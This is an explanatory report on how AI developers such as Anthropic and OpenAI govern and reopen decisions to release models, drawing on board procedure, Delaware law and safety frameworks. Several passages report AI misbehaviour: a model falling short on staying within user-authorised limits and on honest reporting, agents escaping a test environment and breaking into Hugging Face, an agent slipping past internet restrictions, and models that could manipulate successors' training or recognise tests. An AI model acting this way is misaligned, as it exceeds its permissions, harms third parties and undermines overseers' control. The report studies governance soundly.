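# How AI developers reopen decisions to release a model: who can call for it, who decides, and by what rules

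## What a release decision is and who takes it

A release decision is an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's decision to let people use a model. The users may be the developer's own staff, a few selected customers, the general public, or anyone who downloads the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, test a model for dangerous abilities and unreliable behaviour before deciding. What they learn afterwards, sometimes from outsiders who have found a way round the model's safeguards, may put the decision in doubt.

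Reconsideration means taking up a release decision again, before or after the company has carried it out, with the power to confirm, change or reverse it. Without that power, the process is only a review. For example, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's periodic risk reports discuss whether certain past decisions to use a model internally still look reasonable in light of new information. These discussions count as reconsideration only if someone can change or reverse the decisions as a result.

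### The forms of release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In research, staff train and test the model in sealed-off computer environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The first release decision therefore comes when employees start to work with the model, which may be well before the public hears of it.

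Internal use is the easiest form to stop, because the developer controls every account and machine, but its effects are harder to undo. Anthropic's policy covers the danger that a misaligned model (one with goals its developer did not intend), if widely used inside an AI company, could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence staff use to judge their safety. Switching off the first model would leave those successors in place. Internal use is also less publicly documented. Anthropic's risk reports cover every model the company has deployed publicly, but they cover an internal model only if the company determines that it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report.

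When a developer releases a model to selected customers, it knows who they are and can close their accounts one by one. These customers sometimes get the model with looser safeguards. Anthropic's plans, for example, include exempting trusted users from its classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's use for dangerous content. The same model can therefore be generally available with a safeguard and available to selected customers without it, and a body that reconsiders a release has to know which of the two it is reviewing.

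In a general release, the model usually runs on servers that the developer controls, and the public reaches it through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can still withdraw it. OpenAI already has systems to take down models that it serves to outside users, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). However, the developer cannot take back answers the model has already given, and customers who have built products on the model lose a service they rely on. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies that others have made, so it can fully reverse the decision only before publication.

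### Holding back a model and withdrawing one

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had expected to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* gives safety as the reason. In *OpenAI fires researchers who 'mishandled sensitive information'*, Bell cites Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on staying within the limits users had authorised and on how it reported its work to them. Jain added that OpenAI also wants development to be safe inside the company, but that for models it ships to users it has "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment". A company that sets a higher bar for outside users can keep a model from the public and still let its employees work with it.

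This was a case of holding back a planned release, whereas withdrawal takes a model away from people who already use it. Holding back a release is expensive. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes a chief executive who has promised delivery to customers and reserved computing capacity, and whose finance chief expects a shortfall in the quarter. It advises boards to have the finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve any launch. Withdrawal also disrupts existing users and usually involves admitting that the earlier decision was wrong.

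Rules for delaying a release may not cover withdrawing a model that is already out. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the company's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors, authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. For models already released, the company promised the committee reports on continuing monitoring but did not spell out a power to withdraw them. Anyone drafting such a rule would do well to mention both delay and withdrawal.

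The Astra episode also may not have been a reconsideration. OpenAI reversed a release decision only if someone with authority had already approved the October launch. If October was just a planned date, the company's first release decision on the model was not to launch it.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on how they assess severe risks and what they require before development or release. The framework usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The company plans classifiers, access controls and protection against theft of the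 weights for models at that level. Another threshold concerns AI research. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. People have to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, and their judgment can change once the model is in use.

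Frameworks are mostly voluntary, and developers revise them often. Anthropic issued nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company states that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Anyone reconsidering an old release decision may therefore find that the standard has changed, and will need a rule on which version applies.

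### The layers of authority

Management usually decides whether to release a model. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares that decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who carries out the safety framework.

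Management takes advice from an internal safety group of senior staff who review the test results. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, assesses risks and recommends safeguards. Even an expert and well-informed advisory group may have no power to stop a release, and its members work for the people they advise.

The board of directors sits above management and oversees the company on behalf of those who elected it. A board can in principle overrule management on a single product, but its best-known power is to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, Altman was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety. The affair is therefore weak evidence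 of how boards handle dangerous models, but somewhat better evidence that a board may be unable to enforce a decision it has the formal power to make.

Boards hand specialised work to committees of a few directors. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which had two members in October 2026, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If one of them is absent, the committee can act only if its quorum, the number of members who must be present, is one.

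Some developers have another body above the board. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's commercial company but appoints and removes all of the company's directors. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees outside management who have no financial stake and who elect a majority of the board. Both bodies exercise power mainly by choosing directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic's trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. It can replace directors and wait for the new ones to act, which would be slow if a model were already causing harm.

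The last group is the shareholders, or the members in an organisation that has members instead. They usually elect directors and vote on a few large matters, but have no say over a product launch. Their votes need not be proportional to their investment. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document with which the company offered its shares to the public, each ordinary share carries one vote, while one special share that belongs to the seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so the public shareholders could not outvote the founders on these matters even if they all agreed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can also overrule the trust.

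### Public benefit corporations

Both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are public benefit corporations. In an ordinary company, directors who turn down a large profit for the good of outsiders risk a claim that they have failed the shareholders. Anthropic is incorporated in the US state of Delaware, where the law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

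In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors had a duty to sell, whatever they thought of him as an owner. In a public benefit corporation, they could have weighed other considerations. By the same reasoning, directors of an AI developer that is a public benefit corporation have a defence if they keep a profitable model off the market. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) likewise describes how this legal form lets a board pursue profit and public purpose together.

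The legal form of a public benefit corporation widens what directors may take into account in release decisions, but it does not follow that they will use that freedom, and the form gives nobody the right to make them reconsider a decision. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that the form leaves directors without direct accountability to stakeholders other than the shareholders, and gives this as a reason for creating the trust. Experts told Boston 25 News that Anthropic keeps wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. There is little experience to go on, because the few such companies already on the stock market, among them the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic.

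### Four powers that are easy to confuse

Words like "oversight" and "stop" don't distinguish between four rights that a company can give to different people. The power to call is the right to send a past decision back to the body that can change it. The power to restrict is the right to stop or limit the model's use temporarily. The power to decide anew is the right to confirm, change or reverse the release. The right to be informed is the weakest of the four, but the others depend on it because people can't act on a problem they don't know about.

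In an invented example, a company's model has been open to the public for six weeks when the head of testing learns that outsiders have found a reliable way round its safeguard against questions about nerve agents. Under the company's rules, she can require the board's safety committee to reconsider the release, and the committee must then meet within five days. She cannot change the model or restrict access to it. The engineer on duty can restrict it to selected customers for 72 hours, but he cannot bring the matter to the committee. Only the committee can confirm or reverse the release, and it reconsiders a past release only when someone with the power to require a review uses it. The trust that elects most of the directors gets a copy of the outcome.

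The head of testing can call for the release decision to be reopened but cannot restrict the model or make the decision. The engineer can restrict the model at once, but only for three days, and cannot get the question settled. Each rule looks sensible by itself. But if both people act promptly and the committee meets on the fifth day, the public has the model back for two days, with the flaw still in it, although nobody has decided that this should happen.

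Real arrangements split the powers in similar ways. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report and the plans that follow from it, then inform the board and the trust. The board and the trust must give their own approval only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. Sharma wants companies to also separate the authority to impose a pause from the authority to override it, and to have whoever overrides a pause record the reasons before the release.

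### What outsiders can read

AI developers publish their safety frameworks but not most of their bylaws, committee charters and minutes, where one would expect to find who may call a meeting, how quickly, and what happened the last time someone called one. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when "they're not required to make very much public".

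Because of Anthropic's share offering, its proposed charter and trust agreement have been on file with the American securities regulator since October 2026, and anyone can read them. OpenAI submitted its registration statement confidentially, as Wehner (2026) reported in June in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, so the two companies can't be compared on equal terms. Even Anthropic's documents leave gaps. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on questions such as the release of a dangerous model. The Responsible Scaling Policy does name the decision-makers, but the board can amend it after consulting the trust, whereas changes to the company's basic structure need the agreement of several parties. Sharma, who had both the filing and the policy, still had to ask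 how a disagreement among management, the board and the trust would be resolved. The answer may be in a committee charter that no outsider has seen, so the lack of a public rule is weak evidence that a company has none.

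## How boards, committees and members' meetings can reopen a decision

Where a company has no special rule for reopening a release decision, its directors depend on the general rules for meetings. These come from company law and from manuals of procedure that a group can choose to adopt. The best-known American manual is *Robert's Rules of Order*, which Henry Martyn Robert first published in 1876 and which many churches, unions, school boards and professional societies use. Corporate boards seldom adopt it in full, but it is a useful model for drafting rules on reopening decisions. It sets out in detail who may bring back a settled question, how soon, and with how many votes, most of which company law leaves open.

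### Reconsider, rescind and amend

An early edition of *Robert's Rules of Order*, available online as Clemson University's *Some Main and Unclassified Motions*, gives a meeting three ways to change a decision.

A motion to reconsider is a proposal to vote again on something the meeting has just decided. Only a member who voted with the winning side may move it, and only on the day of the vote or the next day, but anyone may second it. A simple majority is enough, even if the original decision needed more. If the motion passes, the question returns to where it stood before the vote, and the meeting must decide it again.

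As soon as a member moves to reconsider a decision, nobody may carry it out until the meeting has dealt with the motion. If nobody takes the motion up, the suspension ends with the session or, in a body that meets at least quarterly, at the close of the next regular session. Robert also devised a version for large societies where few members attend. If a member thinks a chance majority is about to do something most of the society would oppose, the member can vote with that majority and then move to reconsider in a form that the meeting cannot take up until another day, which leaves time to alert the absent members.

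A motion to rescind cancels an earlier decision, and a motion to amend something previously adopted changes part of it. Any member may make either motion, regardless of how they voted or how long ago the decision was made. Either motion passes by a majority vote if members received notice at the previous meeting or in the call for the current one. Without notice, it needs two-thirds of the votes or a majority of the entire membership. The original decision stays in force until the motion passes. If the decision was to release a model, rescinding it would mean withdrawing the model, while amending it might mean restricting the model to selected customers.

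The deadline makes the ordinary motion to reconsider nearly useless for a release, since a flaw found in the sixth week is found far too late to use it. A body can set a longer deadline. MRSC's *Changing Course*, a guide for local governments in Washington State, notes that many governing bodies there allow the motion at the next regular meeting, which they can do because their own rules outrank the manual.

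The committee rule in Robert's Rules of Order suits releases better. A committee may reconsider a vote no matter how much time has passed, as long as everyone who voted with the winning side is present or has had notice. Any member who did not vote with the losing side can make the motion, including one who was absent or abstained. However, a member who voted against a release and turned out to be right still cannot move to reconsider it, and on a committee of three that may leave nobody willing to. A drafter who borrows the committee rule should drop the restriction on who can make the motion.

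The manual also lets any two committee members call a meeting if they believe the chair has failed to call a necessary one, unless the parent body has set a larger number. Jim Slaughter, a parliamentarian, quotes this rule from the current twelfth edition.

### Decisions already carried out

Under the manual, a meeting cannot reconsider or rescind a vote once someone has acted on it in a way that the meeting cannot undo, because cancelling the vote would leave the act in place. Michigan State University Extension's *Parliamentary procedure* gives a completed purchase as an example. Under the early edition, a meeting also cannot reconsider or rescind a vote that amounts to a contract once the other party knows of it, because that party is then relying on the promise.

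Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but giving access to a model on the developer's own servers is not, because the company grants that access anew each day. The early edition bars a motion to reconsider a vote that members have "partially executed", which would include a vote to release any model already open to customers. It bars a motion to rescind only after something irreversible has been done, so a board could still rescind the permission for future use.

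Read strictly, the exception for contracts would stop a board from rescinding a release that the company had promised to a customer. A drafter can avoid this by defining a release decision as a continuing permission that the board may end at any time, and by making sure that customer contracts reserve the company's right to suspend the model.

### How a Delaware board reverses itself

Robert's Rules let a board with about a dozen or fewer members present proceed less formally, according to McClintock's *Robert's Rules for Committees and Small Boards*. Even where a board has adopted Robert's Rules, the law and the organisation's bylaws override them, as the Robert's Rules Association's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. For a company incorporated in Delaware, as Anthropic is, Delaware law is therefore the place to start.

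Under Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board acts by the vote of a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum. The quorum is a majority of all the directors unless the company's charter or bylaws set another number. On a board of seven, four directors make a quorum, and three of those four can reverse a decision to release a model. The section sets no deadline for reversing an earlier vote, and it does not require the director who proposes the reversal to have voted for the release.

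Abstentions can change the result, because Delaware counts the majority against the directors present and not against the votes cast. Suppose all seven attend, three vote to withdraw a model, two vote to keep it and two abstain. The motion fails, since three is not a majority of seven. Under the manual's usual rule it would pass by three to two. A director who abstains on a withdrawal in Delaware is in effect voting to leave the model in use. (Directors who stand aside because of a conflict of interest raise a separate problem about quorum.)

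A valid vote is thus fairly easy to win if the directors agree. The harder part is getting the matter before a valid meeting.

The easiest place to reopen a release decision is a regular board meeting. According to *Terminating the CEO*, a memo by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the statute does not define "regular meeting", but bylaws often do, and the term generally means a meeting scheduled in advance as part of a series. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014), Allegro's directors had dismissed its chief executive, Klaassen, at a regular meeting without warning him. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are not entitled to advance notice of a regular meeting or of particular items on its agenda unless the bylaws require it. Under this rule, a director can raise an old release decision at a regular meeting without announcing it beforehand.

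Raising a matter does not oblige the other members to consider it, and a chair who controls the agenda may leave it off. Under Robert's Rules, the president proposes an agenda and the members adopt it. Before they do, any member may move to add an item. A board could copy that rule into its bylaws without adopting the rest of the manual.

### Special meetings and notice

For the board to meet between regular meetings, someone has to call a special meeting. Section 141 does not specify who may do so, and the bylaws can give the power to the chair, the chief executive, any single director, or a stated number of directors. Nothing in the section prevents the bylaws from also naming an employee who is not a director, such as the head of safety testing. If they name only the chief executive, the person who approved a release also controls whether the board reviews it before the next regular meeting.

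Whoever calls the meeting must notify every director. In a dispute over the company Cerego, the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company cases, found that one director had not received the notice the bylaws required for a special meeting. It treated the meeting and everything done there as void, or without legal effect. If a board withdrew a model at such a meeting, the original release decision would still stand.

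A court may overturn a board's decision even if the notice of the meeting complied with the bylaws. In *Ghatty v. Mudili* (Will, 2025), three members of a five-person board had tried to remove the other two as company officers. The bylaws let the president call a special meeting on three days' notice without stating its purpose, and according to Delaware Litigation's *Bait and Switch Board Meeting Notice Renders Officer Removals Improper* (2025), the court accepted that the notice complied. It still ruled against the three because the notice had concealed what they meant to do, and the two officers kept their posts. Sidley's *Chancery to Directors* reports that the court rejected the excuse that the two officers could not have won the vote, since fair notice is also meant to make a real discussion possible.

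Someone who calls a meeting to reopen a release should therefore name the model and the decision in the notice, and state that the board may withdraw the model. If the notice promised only a "product update", a chief executive who objected would have grounds to challenge the result. The challenge might not succeed. The Supreme Court held in *Klaassen* that deceiving a director makes a board's action voidable, meaning a court can set it aside but may decline to if the person complaining has gone along with it. Klaassen lost partly because he had helped his successor settle in. But a company with a possibly dangerous model in use would not want to wait for a court to decide whether the board's withdrawal was valid.

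A board can give fair notice and still meet quickly. Bylaws can set the notice period in hours, and Delaware lets directors attend by telephone or video unless the charter or bylaws restrict it. Directors can also act without a meeting if all of them consent in writing. This works well only for a withdrawal that nobody disputes, because a single director can block it by not signing.

Directors can also use written consent to agree to a restriction in advance. The Delaware statute lets a director sign a consent that takes effect when a specified event occurs, up to 60 days after signing. On the day they approve a release, all the directors could sign a consent to restrict the model if, for example, an outside tester confirms a way round a particular safeguard. The board would then not need to meet when that happened. Any director could revoke the consent before the event, and the board would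 have to renew it after 60 days, but it would cover the first weeks of a release, when outsiders first test the model.

### Handing the decision to a committee

Delaware law lets a board delegate the reconsideration of releases to a committee of one or more directors. The board can give that committee nearly all of the board's powers. The main exceptions are changes to the bylaws and matters that the law requires shareholders to approve. Withdrawing a product is neither, so the board can authorize a safety committee to reverse a release without further board approval.

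A committee has only the authority that the board's resolution or the bylaws give it. A committee with a mandate to "review" safety may have no power to withdraw anything. How hard the authority is to remove depends on which document grants it. If the board granted it by resolution, the board can generally remove it by another resolution, perhaps just after the committee has used it. Authority granted in a bylaw is somewhat harder to remove, and authority granted in the charter is harder still.

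Members of such a committee must be directors, so a company cannot add its head of testing as a voting member unless she is a director. To give a non-director some of the board's powers, the company must provide for this in its charter, which Delaware allows.

Small committees can move quickly, but absences easily stop them. The default quorum is a majority of the members, so a committee of two, like Anthropic's safety and risk committee, needs both unless the company has set a lower number. The law permits a quorum as low as one-third, or one person on a committee of two. The bylaws can also let the members who attend appoint another director to replace an absent member. For a committee that may have to meet on a holiday weekend, appointing a replacement seems better than lowering the quorum, since it keeps two people in the decision.

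### What shareholders and members can do

Under Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*, the board or anyone authorised by the charter or bylaws can call a special meeting of shareholders. The company must give between 10 and 60 days' notice and state the purpose. Shareholders have no general right to call a special meeting, so those without that power may have to wait for the annual meeting, which a court can order if 13 months have passed since the last one.

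Shareholders at a meeting usually can't order the company to withdraw a model, because the law gives the management of the business to the board unless the charter provides otherwise. Their strongest power is to remove directors, which they can normally do by a majority of shares and without giving a reason. But if directors serve staggered terms, so that only some come up for election each year, shareholders can remove them only for cause unless the charter allows removal without it. And if one class of shares elects certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause.

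Both exceptions matter at Anthropic. The Standard reports that its board will divide into three groups with three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special shares no longer exist. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors through its own class of shares. Ordinary shareholders could embarrass the directors by meeting about a dangerous model, but would find it hard to replace them.

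A majority shareholder is in a much stronger position and may not need a meeting. Klaassen, who held most of Allegro's voting power, delivered written consents that purported to remove two directors and elect three new ones. The Court of Chancery upheld one removal and one election. Directors elected this way would still have to meet and reconsider the release.

Many nonprofits are nonstock corporations, which have members in place of shareholders. In Delaware, the same rule applies to them as to stock corporations: the governing body, or anyone the charter or bylaws name, may call a special meeting. One-third of the members is a quorum unless those documents say otherwise. The charter of a nonstock corporation can also depart from the usual management structure, so a founder could have the members decide on releases directly. Robert wrote his manual for members' meetings, and its rules on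 notice and absent majorities suit them better than they suit a board of seven.

### Choices for a drafter

Calling for a reconsideration should take fewer people than approving one. Under Robert's Rules of Order, two people, a mover and a seconder, can put a motion to reconsider before a meeting, but passing it takes a majority. If both steps require a majority, the board will meet to reconsider only when the outcome is already clear, and a director who has noticed something the others missed will have no formal way to show them.

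Robert's Rules of Order lets a majority rescind a decision if members had notice of the motion, and requires two-thirds if they did not. A board could likewise let a majority withdraw a model at a meeting called with three days' notice, and require two-thirds at one called with an hour's notice or less. The danger is that a higher threshold favours leaving the model in use. A drafter who worries more about harm than about hasty withdrawals might require two-thirds only for permanent withdrawal, and let a simple majority restrict the model until a fuller meeting can be held.

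A requirement that the caller bring new evidence is better applied to the second call on the same release than to the first. It would keep a defeated minority from forcing the same vote every month. But someone has to rule on what counts as new, and if that person is the chief executive or the chair, the power to call moves to them. The requirement would also shut out a director who realises that the board misread the evidence it already had. Robert took a similar approach. He required no new evidence for a first reconsideration, but he forbade a meeting to reconsider a question twice unless it had materially amended the question in between.

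Limits on how often a decision can be reconsidered are open to abuse. Robert describes a habit in the US Congress: as soon as an important bill passes, the member in charge of it moves to reconsider the vote and then to lay that motion aside, which defeats the motion and prevents anyone else from making it. If a company allowed one reconsideration per release, supporters of the release could similarly call for a review in its first week and confirm the decision, using up the right before outsiders had found anything. If the limit applies only to calls based on the same evidence, an early review does not block a later one based on new evidence.

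The drafter must also decide what happens if the body reaches no decision. Suppose six directors attend and split three to three. On a motion to rescind the release, the tie defeats the motion and the model stays released. But if the board had first voted to reconsider, it would be deciding afresh whether to release the model, and the same tie would defeat the release. The outcome can therefore depend on which motion the board votes on first, and few directors would know that beforehand. A rule can prevent this by stating the outcome of a tie, a missed deadline or a meeting without a quorum. One simple method is to approve each release for a fixed period, say 90 days, after which the approval lapses unless a majority renews it.

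### How many directors should it take to call?

In a hypothetical example, a board has seven directors, a released model has a serious flaw, and each director independently has a 20% chance of seeing it. The chance that all seven miss it is 0.8⁷, or 21%, so at least one director sees it 79% of the time. Exactly one sees it 37% of the time, two or more see it 42% of the time, and four or more see it only 3% of the time.

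If the release is sound and each director has a 5% chance of mistakenly wanting to reopen the decision, at least one director will want to reopen it 30% of the time, at least two 4% of the time, and at least four 0.02% of the time.

Letting one director call a meeting therefore catches the most flaws but also causes the most needless meetings. The numbers depend on how common flaws are. If ten in every hundred releases are seriously flawed, a one-director rule produces about 35 calls per hundred releases, of which 8 concern real flaws. A two-director rule produces about 8 calls, of which 4 concern real flaws. The one-director rule catches about four more flawed releases but causes about 23 more meetings over sound ones. That seems worthwhile if a call takes up an evening of the directors' time, but much less so if every call makes the model unavailable to users in the meantime.

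These figures assume that the directors form their views separately, but they usually hear the same briefing from the same managers. If it leaves out a worrying test result, all seven are likely to miss the problem, and if it presents a harmless result as serious, several may be alarmed. In the extreme case, all seven always reach the same view. The chance of a call is then 20% for a real flaw and 5% for a false alarm, whether the rule requires one director or four.

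A case in between is more realistic. Suppose that half the time no director can see the flaw from the briefing, and half the time each director has a 40% chance of seeing it, so each director's overall chance is still 20%. For sound releases, suppose half the briefings give each director a 10% chance of a false alarm and the other half give none.

| Directors needed to call | Real flaw, separate views | Real flaw, shared briefing | False alarm, separate views | False alarm, shared briefing |
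|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 79% | 49% | 30% | 26% |
| Two | 42% | 42% | 4% | 7% |
| Four | 3% | 14% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

The shared briefing removes most of the advantage of letting a single director call for a decision to be reopened. The one-director rule catches 49% of flaws and the two-director rule 42%, but the one-director rule still produces about three and a half times as many false alarms. On these assumptions, requiring two directors would be reasonable. The two-director rule may also do better in practice than in the table, because a director who sees a problem can explain it to a colleague.

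No threshold helps if all the directors rely on a briefing that omits the flaw. They need different sources of information. One director might talk to the testers without managers present, and another might read an outside assessor's report in full. Delaware law lets any director examine company records for a purpose reasonably related to the job, and a company that refuses has to prove that the purpose is improper. But the law also protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them, so a busy director may see little reason to look further, despite having a duty of oversight. A company that wants separate judgments from its directors will have to arrange the separate sources itself.

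## Recording a release decision and setting the events that reopen it

A decision record is a document, written when a release is approved, that gives the reasons in enough detail for someone else to check them later. Directors who reconsider the release can use it to work out what has changed since they approved it. If the minutes record only that the board discussed safety and approved the launch, directors can't tell whether a new test result contradicts something they relied on or repeats a weakness they had already accepted. A decision record also makes it easier to choose triggers, the events that oblige someone to reconsider the decision, because the board can identify what would undermine each reason.

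### What the record should contain

The invented company from earlier, whose model had a safeguard against questions about nerve agents, might have written this record on the day it approved the release:

| Part of the record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | With safeguards on, version 4.2 gave useful answers to 1 of 200 questions about nerve agents. Testers tried 30 known workarounds but did not retrain the model. |
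| Assumptions | Users cannot switch off the classifier. The model cannot run code or reach the internet. |
| Safeguards required | The classifier screens all public use. Engineers respond to a reported workaround within two hours. |
| Dissent | One tester expects outsiders to find a reliable workaround within two months. |
| Owner | The head of product safety, by name. |
| Review date | 90 days after launch. |

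The evidence should include what the testers did not try. In the log of changes to its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations in the framework's first year left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company had noted the gaps in an internal report and thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. If a tester later used one of those techniques and found the model more capable, nobody could claim that the original decision had allowed for that result.

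The record must also identify the exact model, because approval of one version is poor evidence about the next. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in the tests that led OpenAI to hold it back, according to the Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

People tend to leave assumptions out of a decision record because they take them for granted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument about misaligned models into numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. Anyone who later finds evidence that they do knows which claims to check again.

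Under its policy, Anthropic will keep its practices in line with the safeguards in a Risk Report or track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in a later report. This lets engineers make routine improvements, but the company could also weaken a safeguard months before disclosing it. A decision record can list the safeguards the approval depends on and make removing any of them a trigger for reopening the decision.

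A drafter can borrow rules on dissent and ownership from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines require someone who didn't help draft the safety argument to write a dissenting report on its weaknesses, and the training team must reply. Assigning this task keeps criticism from depending on one employee's courage. But an assigned critic may treat the task as a formality, so the record should also include unprompted objections. If a flaw appears later, the record then shows whether the board was warned and why it went ahead.

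The same guidelines make a senior leader directly responsible for the safety argument and for the response to incidents. The owner of a release record would watch for triggers and report them. Since the owner probably argued for the release, other people need the power to call for reconsideration too.

### Events that can reopen a decision

A company chooses its own triggers for reopening a release decision, apart from those set by law. The simplest is a date, because a scheduled review doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem or daring to mention it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, found that developers' policies typically schedule evaluations during training, before release and after release. But scheduled reviews are slow to catch problems. If problems arise at random times and reviews are six months apart,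 a problem waits three months on average for the next review.

Reviewing more often can make each review worse. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and the company once finished a round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led to rushed testing. That explanation is plausible, but an interval only weakly constrains a company that can double it after missing it. A policy could require the board's safety committee to approve any extension.

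A new capability finding is evidence that a model can do something the approval assumed it could not. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with a High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with a Critical capability also needs them during development. The drafter's main choice is how much certainty the rule should require. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, so a rule that required proof would have made the company wait to act. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then extended a strict monitoring rule to all use of Astra that involved tools.

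Safeguards fail more often. Outsiders constantly look for jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, and a board can't meet about each one. In 2024, Anthropic planned to repair most jailbreaks by retraining its classifiers, to tighten the model's instructions when it couldn't repair one immediately, and to send unclear cases to human reviewers. When a jailbreak defeats a safeguard that the approval depended on, the developer should reopen the release decision if engineers can't restore the safeguard within a stated time, or if new jailbreaks keep defeating it after each repair.

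Incidents are harder to dispute because they have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that act through software tools, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and assessed each workload before letting it resume. A company that waits for an incident accepts the first harm, so near misses should also be triggers. In September one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in response.

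A release decision can also go out of date when a company changes how it uses the model, even if nothing has gone wrong. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers argue that a system is safe only under particular conditions, which they call its operational design domain. A company may approve a model as a chatbot and later let it read customers' email or work unattended for days. No test result changes, and the product staff who add the feature may not realize that it affects safety. A change in use therefore works best as a trigger for reopening the decision when it is tied to a step that staff can't skip. For example, the company could block a model's access to any new tool until someone has checked the decision record.

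The conduct of competitors is the most contentious trigger. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Its policy therefore includes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
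- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay.

A competitor's progress can thus loosen the rules as well as tighten them. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one of these situations applies. Reopening a decision because a rival has a better safeguard is fairly safe, since the worst outcome is an unnecessary review. It is riskier to do so because a rival has a new model, since a company under commercial pressure can easily persuade itself that it has lost its lead.

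### Automatic triggers and human judgement

An automatic trigger depends on a fact that nobody has to interpret, such as a date. Under OpenAI's training guidelines, for instance, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time. A trigger based on whether a model could help a novice make a weapon takes judgement, and people who want to keep the model in use can argue for weeks about whether it has been met.

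When an alert signals a likely violation of a critical security boundary in OpenAI's research systems, staff judge whether it is a false alarm. The company expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish that it is within 30 minutes, Help Net Security reports. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring, which runs even when nothing is paused, adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

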